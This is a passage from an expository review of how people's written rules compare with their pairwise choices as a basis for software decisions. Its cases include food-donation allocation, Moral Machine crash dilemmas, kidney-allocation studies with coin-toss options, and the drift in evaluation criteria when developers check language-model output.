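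The researchers then showed participants 32 phones and asked which they would consider buying, and repeated the exercise three weeks later. Rules taken from the e-mails predicted the answers about as well as rules inferred from choices, and better than rules from a structured questionnaire. A second study used cars, with many more features. In that study, rules from the e-mails predicted better than both the questionnaire and a conjoint model that added up part-worths.

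Written rules did better here than in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where an AI agent given people's instructions did slightly worse than one given their past choices. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Phones and cars have named features, so a rule like "no flip phones" is easy to write, whereas few people have words for how they feel about a 20% chance of $4. Participants also only had to say which products they would consider, and rules suit that task because people use them at this stage to rule products out. If the researchers had asked for the best of the 32 phones, the e-mails might have done worse, since a list of unacceptable features doesn't rank the phones that remain.

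The result for cars probably has more to do with the number of features. When a product has more features, a person must make more choices before software can work out what each feature is worth to her, whereas a single sentence such as "it has to seat seven" covers thousands of possible cars.

### Beyond shopping

These studies are of consumers, and some of what makes shopping easy to study is missing in other settings. A phone comes with a list of its features, and the buyer bears the consequences of her own mistakes. A person who tells an agent to "be polite to my clients" has no such list, and her clients bear some of the consequences if the agent gets it wrong.

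Like the respondents, anyone who instructs an agent in advance has to rule things out before she knows what she will be giving up. If the agent obeys, she sees only the options that comply, so she doesn't see the evidence against her rule. Someone who tells a travel agent "no stopovers" won't hear about the flight with a 50-minute stop that costs half as much.

A market researcher wants to forecast what people will buy, including when a bargain leads them to accept a feature they had called unacceptable, but an agent acts for the person who wrote the rule. That person, like the shopper with a history of crisps, may want the agent to hold her to what she wrote.

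An agent could occasionally show a buyer the best option her rule excludes and what she would save, then ask whether the rule still stands, instead of overriding it. This would suit rules about stopovers and batteries. It would be a bad way to treat a customer who has ruled out peanuts because of an allergy, since no discount would make up for them and each offer is another chance to click "yes" by mistake. Asking the follow-up question from the commercial interview once at the start would usually be enough to tell these customers apart.

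## Rules and comparisons for sharing out donated food

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, studied rules that largely affect people other than those who write them. They asked people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food, how it should decide who gets each donation. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, wrote their own scoring rule, and then chose whether the rule or a model of their pairwise choices should represent them.

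Grocery shops and other donors call the charity when they have food about to expire. A staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations and often picks whatever is convenient, so a fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would suggest recipients and spread the food more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, and getting food to poorer ones can mean a longer drive, so someone had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach a needier recipient.

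The researchers put this question to three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together are counted as one volunteer. The project lasted a year, and 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions.

### Two models of the same person

In the first session, participants spent an hour on 40 to 50 comparisons. Each showed two randomly generated organisations, and the participant chose which should get a donation. For each organisation, the screen gave the driving time, the number of clients served, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, and how much the organisation had received recently. The researchers had chosen these factors from earlier interviews about what makes an allocation fair.

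Software then fitted a model to each person's choices. It treats the value of giving the food to recipient *x* as a weighted sum of that recipient's features:

*μ*(*x*) = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ might be the driving time and *β*₁ the weight that the person's choices imply for it. The model allows for inconsistency by assuming that the value a person acts on varies around *μ*(*x*) in a bell curve. One of the researchers, Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, sets the width of this curve so that she chooses *x* over *y* with probability

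Φ(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*))

where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *d*. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *x* is ahead by 1, it is about 84%.

In the second session, participants wrote the scoring rule. They spread out the factors on paper and assigned points to different levels of each one. The organisation with the most points would get the food. Participants could use any range of points and include steps and exceptions that a weighted sum can't represent.

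Suppose a volunteer's fitted model adds 0.1 for each percentage point of poverty and subtracts 0.2 for each minute of driving. Her written rule gives 30 points for a poverty rate above 40%, 15 points for a rate between 25% and 40%, and 10 points for a drive of less than 20 minutes. A bakery has bread to give away, and three organisations could take it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Recipient | Drive | Poverty rate | Fitted model | Written rule |
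|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 10 minutes | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| After-school club | 15 minutes | 35% | 0.5 | 25 |
| Shelter | 30 minutes | 50% | −1 | 30 |

The fitted model ranks the club first and the shelter last, while the rule ranks the shelter first. In the fitted model, each extra minute of driving cancels out two percentage points of poverty. The shelter is 15 minutes further away than the club, so its poverty rate would have to be 30 percentage points higher to make up for the drive, but it is only 15 higher. Under the rule, the shelter gains 15 points on the club for poverty and loses only 10 for the drive. It would lose the same 10 points if the drive took an hour, which the volunteer may not have considered when she wrote the rule.

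### What changed after people wrote a rule

Participants tried out their rules on three to five new comparisons and adjusted the rules. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, and the software fitted their models again. Most of those who finished therefore answered comparisons both before and after writing a rule.

One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some early comparisons and large ones in others. The volunteer seems to have had no settled preference about size at the start, so those comparisons couldn't have revealed one. While writing the rule, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new comparisons to check whether that view held up in different situations. Others also felt they had been inconsistent, particularly in their first few answers, and assigning points helped them sort out their conflicting views.

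Participants also thought about different things in the two tasks. Many found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations. One person from a food pantry said that scoring was easier because it removed the emotion, and the volunteer who had changed their approach to size called it "robotic". A member of the charity's staff focused on travel time in the comparisons, which reminded her of her daily work, but her rule favoured poor neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules makes people think more abstractly and may bring out their ideals, while comparisons bring out what they consider realistic.

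It isn't obvious whether the charity should follow people's written rules or their pairwise choices. Someone who pictures a real shelter when choosing may remember a practical problem that her rule leaves out. But she may also be favouring a place she likes, or reacting to something the researchers had tried to keep out of the decision. They had hidden each organisation's type and address because these can hint at its clients' race, gender or age.

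### How well the two models predicted

Before the third session, participants answered the same 50 additional comparisons, which the software had not used to fit the models. For the 14 people with results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of these answers, and the written rules predicted 78%. The fitted model did better than the written rules for ten people, did worse for three, and tied for one. The eight people who left early did not take this test, but their fitted models predicted 82% of the answers that the researchers had held back from their earlier comparisons.

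The gap of five points is similar to the three points that Ellis and Huang found with lotteries, but with only 14 people it could easily be due to chance. The order of the tasks also favoured the fitted models. Most people gave the software new answers after writing their rules, so for many of them the fitted model reflected more recent views than the rule did, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The models were also fitted to the same kind of question that the test used. And because people wrote their rules before giving the new answers, the models may have partly learned those rules.

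Neither percentage shows how much a model had learned about the individual. Participants largely agreed that food should go to needier places and that shorter drives were better, so a single model of the average participant might have predicted many of the answers. Lee and colleagues don't report how well such a model would have done.

The fitted models also did much worse for some people than the averages suggest. For one volunteer, the fitted model got 56% right, hardly better than guessing, while the volunteer's own rule got 80%. Random answers on the test would not have matched that rule so often, so the problem was more likely in the earlier answers or in the form of the model. The researchers noticed that fitted models tended to do badly when people said they had applied their principles inconsistently, which suggests the problem was in the earlier answers.

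The model's form is also a problem, because a weighted sum can only make an organisation's score rise or fall steadily with size. Several participants instead gave the most points to medium-sized organisations and fewer to small and large ones. When the researchers added squared terms, which can represent a preference for the middle, the models captured the shape of people's views better but predicted slightly fewer of their choices, probably because the software had to estimate more weights from the same small number of answers. The researchers kept the simpler model, which predicted best overall but could still misstate what a person thought about size.

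### Choosing who speaks for you

In the third session, a researcher showed each participant graphs of how the score changed with each factor in the two models, labelled "Model X" and "Model Y". The researcher then went through every test comparison in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, and worked out on paper how each model had reached its score. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing between them.

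Ten of the 15 people chose the fitted model and five their own rules. Those who preferred the fitted model said it reflected their current thinking or balanced the factors with more nuance. Some liked that its scores changed gradually, whereas their own rules often jumped from one level to the next. Four of the five who kept their rules said these were better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what didn't. Their fitted models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations.

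The fifth participant, who directed a shelter and food pantry, kept his rule even though it had predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model had predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions. He didn't trust his own comparisons, so the model's accuracy in predicting them didn't persuade him.

The member of staff whose rule favoured poor neighbourhoods made the opposite choice. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her operational habits, but she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She does the job every day, so she may have been right to correct an unrealistic rule. But she may also have gone back to an old habit, which is slightly worrying because dispatchers' convenient choices were part of the reason the charity wanted an algorithm.

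These two cases are more informative than the overall vote. If the 15 participants had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would have come up about 30% of the time. The participants had also answered an e-mail from the charity and stayed with the project for months, so they were probably more willing than most to examine their own views. Nearly all were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for these clients.

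Participants saw how many of their answers each model had predicted wrongly, and may simply have picked the one with fewer errors. The fitted model predicted better for ten of the 14 people with results, which is close to the share who chose it. Some participants may also have known which model was which despite the labels "X" and "Y", since a person who had written a rule with steps could have recognised the steps in the graph.

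A typical participant would have seen the fitted model miss about nine times and the rule about eleven, all in comparisons between two random organisations. In real use, the model has to rank hundreds of organisations, and the ones at the top are likely to have extreme values on some factor. A small mistaken preference for large organisations may do little harm in a random pair but still push the largest ones up the list. It would have been useful to show participants the ten organisations each model would recommend for a real donation.

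Participants also had to accept one model or the other as a whole. If a fitted model got travel time right but wrongly favoured large organisations, the participant had to either keep the error or give up everything else the software had learned. She might have preferred to fix the weight on size at zero and let the software fit the other weights. A rule would then determine which factors count, and her comparisons would determine how much.

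### Whether alternating settles a person's view

Lee and colleagues designed the sequence to help people reach reflective equilibrium. The first comparisons would familiarise them with different situations, writing a rule would make their emerging principles explicit, and the next comparisons would test those principles. Participants said the process helped them turn their beliefs into principles they could apply consistently. The volunteer's change of mind about size fits this account well.

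We don't know whether those beliefs were stable, because nobody repeated the exercise weeks later. Any increase in consistency between the first and second sets of comparisons could be due to practice. A fairer test would have one group write a rule between the two sets while another group just answered more comparisons. If writing the rule helps, the first group should answer repeated comparisons more consistently than the second. A third group could start with the rule, since everyone in this study began with comparisons and the first task may influence people's final beliefs.

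The staff member's case also counts against a strong version of the claim. After both tasks, she still had one model that gave more weight to travel time and another that gave more weight to poverty. She settled the conflict by choosing between them rather than adjusting each until they agreed. Alternating between the tasks was still useful because it showed her the conflict. With comparisons alone, she might never have noticed how far her daily decisions were from her ideals.

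### Adding up the models

The charity's software combines the individual models by Borda voting. For each donation, every model ranks all *m* possible recipients, giving *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The software recommends the recipients with the highest totals. Suppose the invented volunteer votes with two other people. One person's model ranks the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third, and the other's ranks the club first, the shelter second and the pantry third. The club beats the shelter by five points to three if the software uses the volunteer's fitted model, but the shelter wins by five to four if it uses her written rule. Choosing the wrong model for one person can therefore send the bread to the wrong recipient.

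Some people's models counted for more than others'. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were only three members of staff, so each one's model had about 15 votes out of 100, while each volunteer's had about three. The staff member's decision to put travel time ahead of poverty therefore carried as much weight as the views of nearly five volunteers. The final software also used models of the eight people who had left early and had never chosen between a rule and a fitted model.

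*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason for using Borda voting. The proof assumes that each predicted ranking differs from the person's true ranking only through random errors. If two recipients' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that these errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The proof doesn't cover errors that most of the models share. If comparisons lead most people to give travel time more weight than they would on reflection, their fitted models will all be wrong in the same direction, and adding voters won't correct the error.

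Lee and colleagues simulated how the combined models would have allocated 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipient organisations that got the least food would have received about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the human dispatchers. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The group's models evidently departed from the dispatchers' habits, even though most participants had chosen to be represented by a model of their comparisons. For the people who had both written rules and a fitted model, running the same simulation once with each would show how much the choice between them affected where the food went.

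Later researchers have used the project to study how to combine people's preferences. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) draws on it to simulate how software could learn a policymaker's way of balancing different people's interests. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use people's preferences about food donations to compare methods of combining them, including some that limit how much any person or group can lose. Their analysis represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features but doesn't address how to estimate the weights. It therefore can't show whether someone like the shelter director, who distrusted his own comparisons, would accept that sum as describing his views.

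## Forced choices about cars and kidneys

The shelter director kept his written rule because he didn't trust his own comparisons. That can be sensible, especially when the comparisons are forced choices that leave out the answer a person wants to give. Researchers have run into this problem with self-driving cars and kidney transplants, where the missing answer is often that neither person should come first.

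### Whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. For example, a woman and a child are crossing the road in front of a car that can't stop in time. The visitor had to choose whether the car stays on course and kills the child or swerves and kills the woman. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories and published the results in 2018.

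The scenarios varied in nine ways, including the age, gender and social status of the people at risk, and the researchers estimated how much each mattered. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, roughly as if they had chosen the young three times out of four. They also tended to spare women over men and the rich over the poor.

A manufacturer that treated these choices as instructions would build a car that takes age and status into account. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from how the Moral Machine posed its dilemmas. They asked people about general policies instead of crashes. One question was whether cars should be programmed to kill children and save elderly people, do the opposite, or treat both equally. Equal treatment was the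 most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except the one about saving more people or fewer.

The Moral Machine researchers replied that the two studies had used different methods. Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time, while the Moral Machine varied nine together, which ordinary surveys can't do because each added attribute greatly increases the number of people needed. Varying attributes together is an advantage if the aim is to compare the importance of age with that of gender or status. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the 40 million forced choices don't record how many people wanted equal treatment.

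Bigman and Gray's questions have their own weaknesses. Few people would like to tell a researcher that cars should be programmed to kill the elderly, so some may have chosen equality because it sounded better. The equality option also doesn't specify what the car should do, such as always staying on course or picking at random. Someone who approves of equality in general might object once she sees that a random draw can kill the child.

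People may also want a machine to act differently from how they would act themselves. According to *Machine Morality*, an article in the University of North Carolina's Endeavors, Bigman argues that people don't want machines to make moral decisions because machines lack a "complete mind". Someone could therefore choose to save the child on the website and still want a car that ignores age.

Both results could be true of the same people, if they state a rule of equality but break it when they choose. Researchers could test this by showing people a particular crash and adding a third option, that the car should ignore the victims' ages. Researchers studying kidney allocation have tried something similar.

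### Allowing a coin toss

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study in which people were asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, and another 62 could also answer that a coin toss should decide. In the table, the "majority patient" is the one who got more votes on a given question.

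| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Coin toss allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could toss a coin did so in 30% of their answers. If they would have chosen at random when forced, forced choices would contain extra noise but no extra bias. We can check this by supposing that a share *q* of the coin tosses would have gone to the majority patient under a forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, then

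(581 + 275*q*) / 930 = 751 / 900

and *q* is about 0.71. So people who would rather have tossed a coin seem to have leaned quite strongly towards one patient when they couldn't.

If every visitor to the Moral Machine had wanted a coin toss but had chosen the young 71% of the time when forced to pick, the website would have recorded a gap of 42 points in favour of the young. The 71% comes from choices about kidney patients, not pedestrians, and is an average over different kinds of question, so this doesn't explain the actual 49-point gap. But it shows that a gap of that size could arise even if few people wanted cars to discriminate by age.

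McElfresh and colleagues give an example of how this can harm someone. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would toss a coin if they could. Software trained on the forced choices would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, so the other patient would have no chance rather than a 50% chance.

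A person may also choose a coin toss for different reasons. The patients may seem about equally deserving, or she may not want to be responsible for the decision. She may also believe that a lottery is the fair way to decide, which is itself a preference and could become a rule.

In a larger study with 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues tried to distinguish some of these reasons. They fitted several models to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin toss at least once. For 27% of them, the best fit was a model in which people toss a coin when the patients are too similar, and for 21% it was one in which people toss a coin when both patients have a strong claim. They fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, so the individual results are uncertain, but similarity probably doesn't explain all the coin tosses.

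Questioning people is slow, so a developer might hope to have a language model answer in their place. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from the GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro generation to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, or to flip a coin. The models rarely chose the coin flip. Replacing "flip a coin" with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference for most models.

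The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions made by people. After training, the models tossed a coin much more often, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also did not toss one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Newer models may do better, but a model that tosses a coin about as often as people do could still do so for different patients.

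Letting language models abstain also changes the measured gap between what they say they value and what they choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They found that allowing neutral answers to abstract questions about values raised the correlation between stated values and forced choices in dilemmas, but allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too brought it close to zero or below.

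### Answers that change between sessions

Some people change their answers when they face the same forced choice again. But repeating the choice may not reveal everyone who was undecided, because an undecided person could lean the same way each time. Boerstler and colleagues invited people to up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session had 60 kidney comparisons, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and their details in a new order.

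One of these comparisons in the second study was between the following patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 53% of the choices. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. Stability averaged 86% for this comparison and at least 99% for the three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed.

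These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because the measure can't fall below 50%. Someone who saw the comparison 20 times and picked at random would still score about 59% on average. Scores also had a standard deviation of 14 points across people, so the average probably combines people who almost always gave the same answer with some who were close to guessing.

Misclicks don't explain much of this. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient would receive the kidney and let the participant go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time, although they may have clicked through the window out of habit. General carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy comparisons.

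Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that the models' predictions differed significantly. Some people may therefore have changed how they weighed the patients' features between sessions. Software that questions each person once can't distinguish these people from those with settled views. Changing answers may also be the only sign that a person wanted a coin toss all along.

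### How people explain their choices

Software can draw the wrong conclusion even from a sincere choice. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum to people's choices, like the one used for the food charity, so each additional dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States in 2024 to see whether they decide like this. The interviewees imagined helping a hospital committee design its rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three comparisons while explaining their reasoning. Two of the comparisons, including the one in the table above, were difficult ones from Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

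Half the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise departed from a steady increase. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but didn't want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Suppose that having dependents at all is worth six extra years of life to someone like this, and that a second dependent adds nothing. (The numbers are invented.) A weighted sum that counts each dependent as three years will make two kinds of mistake:

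- A parent of one is competing with a childless patient who would live five years longer. She chooses the parent, and the model predicts the childless patient.
- A parent of two is competing with a parent of one who would live two years longer. She chooses the parent of one, and the model predicts the parent of two.

Other interviewees ignored small differences, then decided based on a single fact. Some gave a fact more weight in one comparison than in another. For example, one person cared more about the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. A weighted sum cannot represent this because its weights are the same in every comparison.

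The interviews also contain contrary evidence. Keswani and colleagues showed people five descriptions of how they might have decided, including following if-then rules and going with their gut. Many said weighing the facts against one another described them best. They could say which facts mattered more to them, but not how much more.

People may also tidy up their reasoning when they explain it, so their accounts are an imperfect guide to how they choose. Three comparisons are far too few to fit a model to each interviewee, so we don't know how often a weighted sum would have predicted their choices wrongly. Even a model that predicts well can misrepresent a person's reasons, as some participants in the food study found, and this matters most when the software is applied to unusual patients.

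### Fair shares and isolated pairs

A more flexible model would help with thresholds, but some preferences can't be learned from isolated pairs by any model. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show this for rules about how decisions should add up over many cases. They treat a decision rule as a plan that settles every possible case. A person judges such plans by several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible or giving each group its fair share. A pairwise choice covers only one case and leaves the rest of the plan unspecified.

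The following example uses invented numbers but follows one of theirs. In some region, 55% of kidney patients live in the north and 45% in the south. A person wants each part to receive kidneys in proportion. Two kidneys are available, and for each there is one candidate from the north and one from the south, who are otherwise alike. If the north receives a share *n* of the kidneys and the south a share *s*, the unfairness of a plan is

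(*n* − 0.55)² + (*s* − 0.45)²

The two decisions together give these values:

| | Second kidney goes north | Second kidney goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First kidney goes north | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| First kidney goes south | 0.005 | 0.605 |

The person wants one kidney to go north and the other south, but the software presents only the choice about the first. If the second goes south, sending the first north reduces unfairness by 0.6. If the second goes north, sending the first south reduces it by 0.4. She doesn't know where the second will go. If she gives the two possibilities equal weight, sending the first north reduces unfairness by 0.1 on average, so she picks the northern patient.

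She picks the northern patient for the second kidney as well, for the same reason. Software built on the assumption that each kidney can be judged separately will recommend giving both to the north. Her answers contain no mistakes and fit that plan perfectly, but the plan is about 80 times as unfair as the one she wants.

If the two parts of the region had equally many patients, both reductions would be 0.5 and would cancel out. Her wish for fairness would then not affect her answers, so any slight preference, perhaps for patients who would live a little longer, would decide every pair. Flanigan and Si prove that in this situation no software can learn from such comparisons how much fairness matters to her, even with unlimited answers.

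The same difficulty could arise when people want cars to treat men and women equally. Someone who wants crashes to kill equal numbers of each over the years has no reason to favour either in a single crash, so if she is forced to choose, her answer will reflect something other than that goal.

The proof depends on the person knowing nothing about the other cases and treating all their possible outcomes alike. Researchers can often avoid these conditions. The comparisons for the food charity showed how much each organisation had recently received, so a participant who wanted to spread the food evenly could favour the one that had received less. Researchers can also ask people to compare whole policies, which Keswani and colleagues note some have done. A choice between "all kidneys go north" and "each part gets its share" is still pairwise, but it would immediately reveal this person's priority.

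### Torn between two patients

Flanigan and Si's other argument applies even when each case can be judged separately. A person may have strong reasons on both sides and be unable to decide which is stronger. Their model therefore records the evidence for each patient separately, whereas a standard model records only the difference.

Suppose a person is indifferent when the total evidence is less than 0.1, and torn when the total is higher but the two sides differ by less than a fifth of it. The table gives two invented comparisons.

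| | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Total | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a young child, B would live ten years longer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Torn |
| A drinks slightly less than B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |

A standard model treats these two comparisons as the same. With the amount of noise in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts that she will choose patient A about 62% of the time in both.

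But she may have her own way of breaking ties. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees, facing the underweight and obese patients described above, called the choice really difficult and went with the number of years "in a spot of indecisiveness". If the person in our example always does this, she will choose B every time in the first comparison. The software will estimate that ten years of life clearly outweigh a young child, although her reasons slightly favoured A. More comparisons like this will increase the statistical confidence of that wrong estimate.

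Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision in ways the software wasn't designed for. The software learned much less accurately by some measures and only modestly less accurately by others. It needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could say that they were torn or indifferent. This is encouraging, but the simulated people followed the model, and real people may find it harder to tell whether they are torn or indifferent.

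It is also unclear how common indecision is. Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of it in 18. Keswani and colleagues had counted only six people who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. The higher figure includes hedging and going back and forth between the patients, which people naturally do when an interviewer asks them to think aloud. Both figures come from interviews that deliberately included difficult comparisons, so neither measures how often people would be torn over ordinary patients.

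Flanigan and Si propose keeping comparisons but first asking people to state their priorities in their own words, then using the answers to interpret their choices. In the regional example, the person would say that she wants proportional shares, so the software wouldn't mistake her choices for a preference for the north. They leave the details to future work, and someone would still have to translate her sentence into a formula, since "fair shares" could mean shares in proportion to the number of patients, their need or how long they have waited.

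### What only a comparison brings out

People can write a rule without deciding what they would give up for it. The interviewees easily listed facts that should count, but you can't tell from a list which fact should take priority when two conflict. They chose quickly when everything they cared about favoured the same patient, but their priorities became clear only when they had to sacrifice one thing for another.

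A particular case can also suggest a consideration that a person would probably not have included in a general rule. One interviewee imagined that the patient with ten years to gain had a child, and said those years would mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. Separate rules about dependents and years gained would not capture this connection between them. The same person expected to lose sleep over the decision, so the forced choice hid some doubt.

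Bigman and Gray's policy questions could be improved in the same way. People who want a car to treat children and elderly people equally could watch what it does in a few crashes when a random draw decides who is spared, and again when the car always stays on course. If they still wanted equality, it would be harder to dismiss their answer as a nice-sounding principle.

One interviewee said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but midway through a comparison began to count it as a sign of quality of life. The rule may have lacked an exception that the interviewee thought of only when comparing two specific patients. Or the interviewee may have been stuck and looking for anything that would separate the two. Offering a coin toss at that point would help distinguish these explanations, because someone who only wanted a tie-breaker should readily accept it.

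## Criteria that change while people judge a system's output

The interviewee who began to count a kidney patient's ability to work changed a criterion halfway through a comparison. Developers who check a language model's answers also change their criteria, but they usually judge one answer at a time. To approve a single answer, a developer must decide how good is good enough, which a pairwise choice doesn't require. If she becomes stricter, she may reject an answer she accepted last week, even though she still ranks all the answers in the same order. If she approves an answer that breaks her own rule, she hasn't made a rule-breaking choice as defined earlier, because she had no compliant answer to pick instead.

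### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine professionals use it for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built software on language models before.

In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good list, which participants could edit, delete or add to. They then graded individual lists with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Meanwhile, GPT-4 wrote several checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as questions for a language model, and EvalGen kept the check that agreed best with the participant's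 grades.

Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first failed any list in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

The rule about hashtags changed in a different way. When a tweet contained "#Nike", the model sometimes dropped the symbol and listed Nike. One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which checked for the # character and so suited only the second participant. These two may not have changed their minds, because the written rule had never covered this case, whereas the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule had clearly decided on it before abandoning it.

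Shankar and colleagues say that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fix all the criteria before seeing any output. They argue that more time might not help, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced, so a new model or prompt could lead them to change their criteria again. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see which mistakes their students make.

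A study of nine people working for 40 minutes can show that criteria change, but not that they never settle. The criteria were only partly the participants' own, because seven of the nine asked EvalGen for suggestions before grading anything. A suggestion accepted ten minutes ago is easier to drop than a rule one cares about. But the grades may also hide some changes, since one participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output he didn't think was bad to stay consistent with his earlier grades.

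### What experts can write beforehand

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the claim with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants read a request, such as one for breakfast advice, and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria. They assessed each answer against the criteria and did not have to pick the best of the three.

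People changed their criteria after reading the answers, but the experts often wrote detailed criteria as soon as they had seen the request, drawing on their training. One dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily value of fibre. People with established professional standards can therefore set more of their criteria in advance than Shankar and colleagues imply, even if they add others later.

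After reading the answers, people increasingly wrote criteria about features in them. The experts also responded to errors, and the other participants responded to omissions. Five language models given the same task didn't respond to errors or omissions. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by models alone may build in the flaws of the answers they are based on.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of seeing outputs, because the researchers asked everyone to refine or add criteria in the second stage. A control group could have spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the request without seeing any answers. If that group had revised its criteria as much, the changes would have come from further thought rather than from seeing the models' output.

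### Three ways to build a comment filter

Neither study compared written rules with a system that learns from people's verdicts alone. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, with 37 people who couldn't program, mostly undergraduates at two American universities. Participants imagined running a YouTube channel whose gun control videos had gone viral, and built filters to remove the comments they didn't want.

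Each participant first marked 100 real comments "Keep" or "Remove", one at a time. These verdicts later served as the standard for her filters. She then had 15 minutes with each of three methods, in random order:

- With labelling, she marked further comments, and software learned from them. It kept asking about the comments it was least sure of.
- With rules, she listed phrases that would trigger removal and could add exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants.
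- With prompting, she described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if she liked, and GPT-4 applied the description.

The three methods were almost equally accurate, but they made different kinds of errors. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The table gives the average differences in percentage points after 15 minutes.

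| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules compared with labelling | −0.4 | +9.7 | −2.7 |
| Prompting compared with labelling | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 |
| Prompting compared with rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 |

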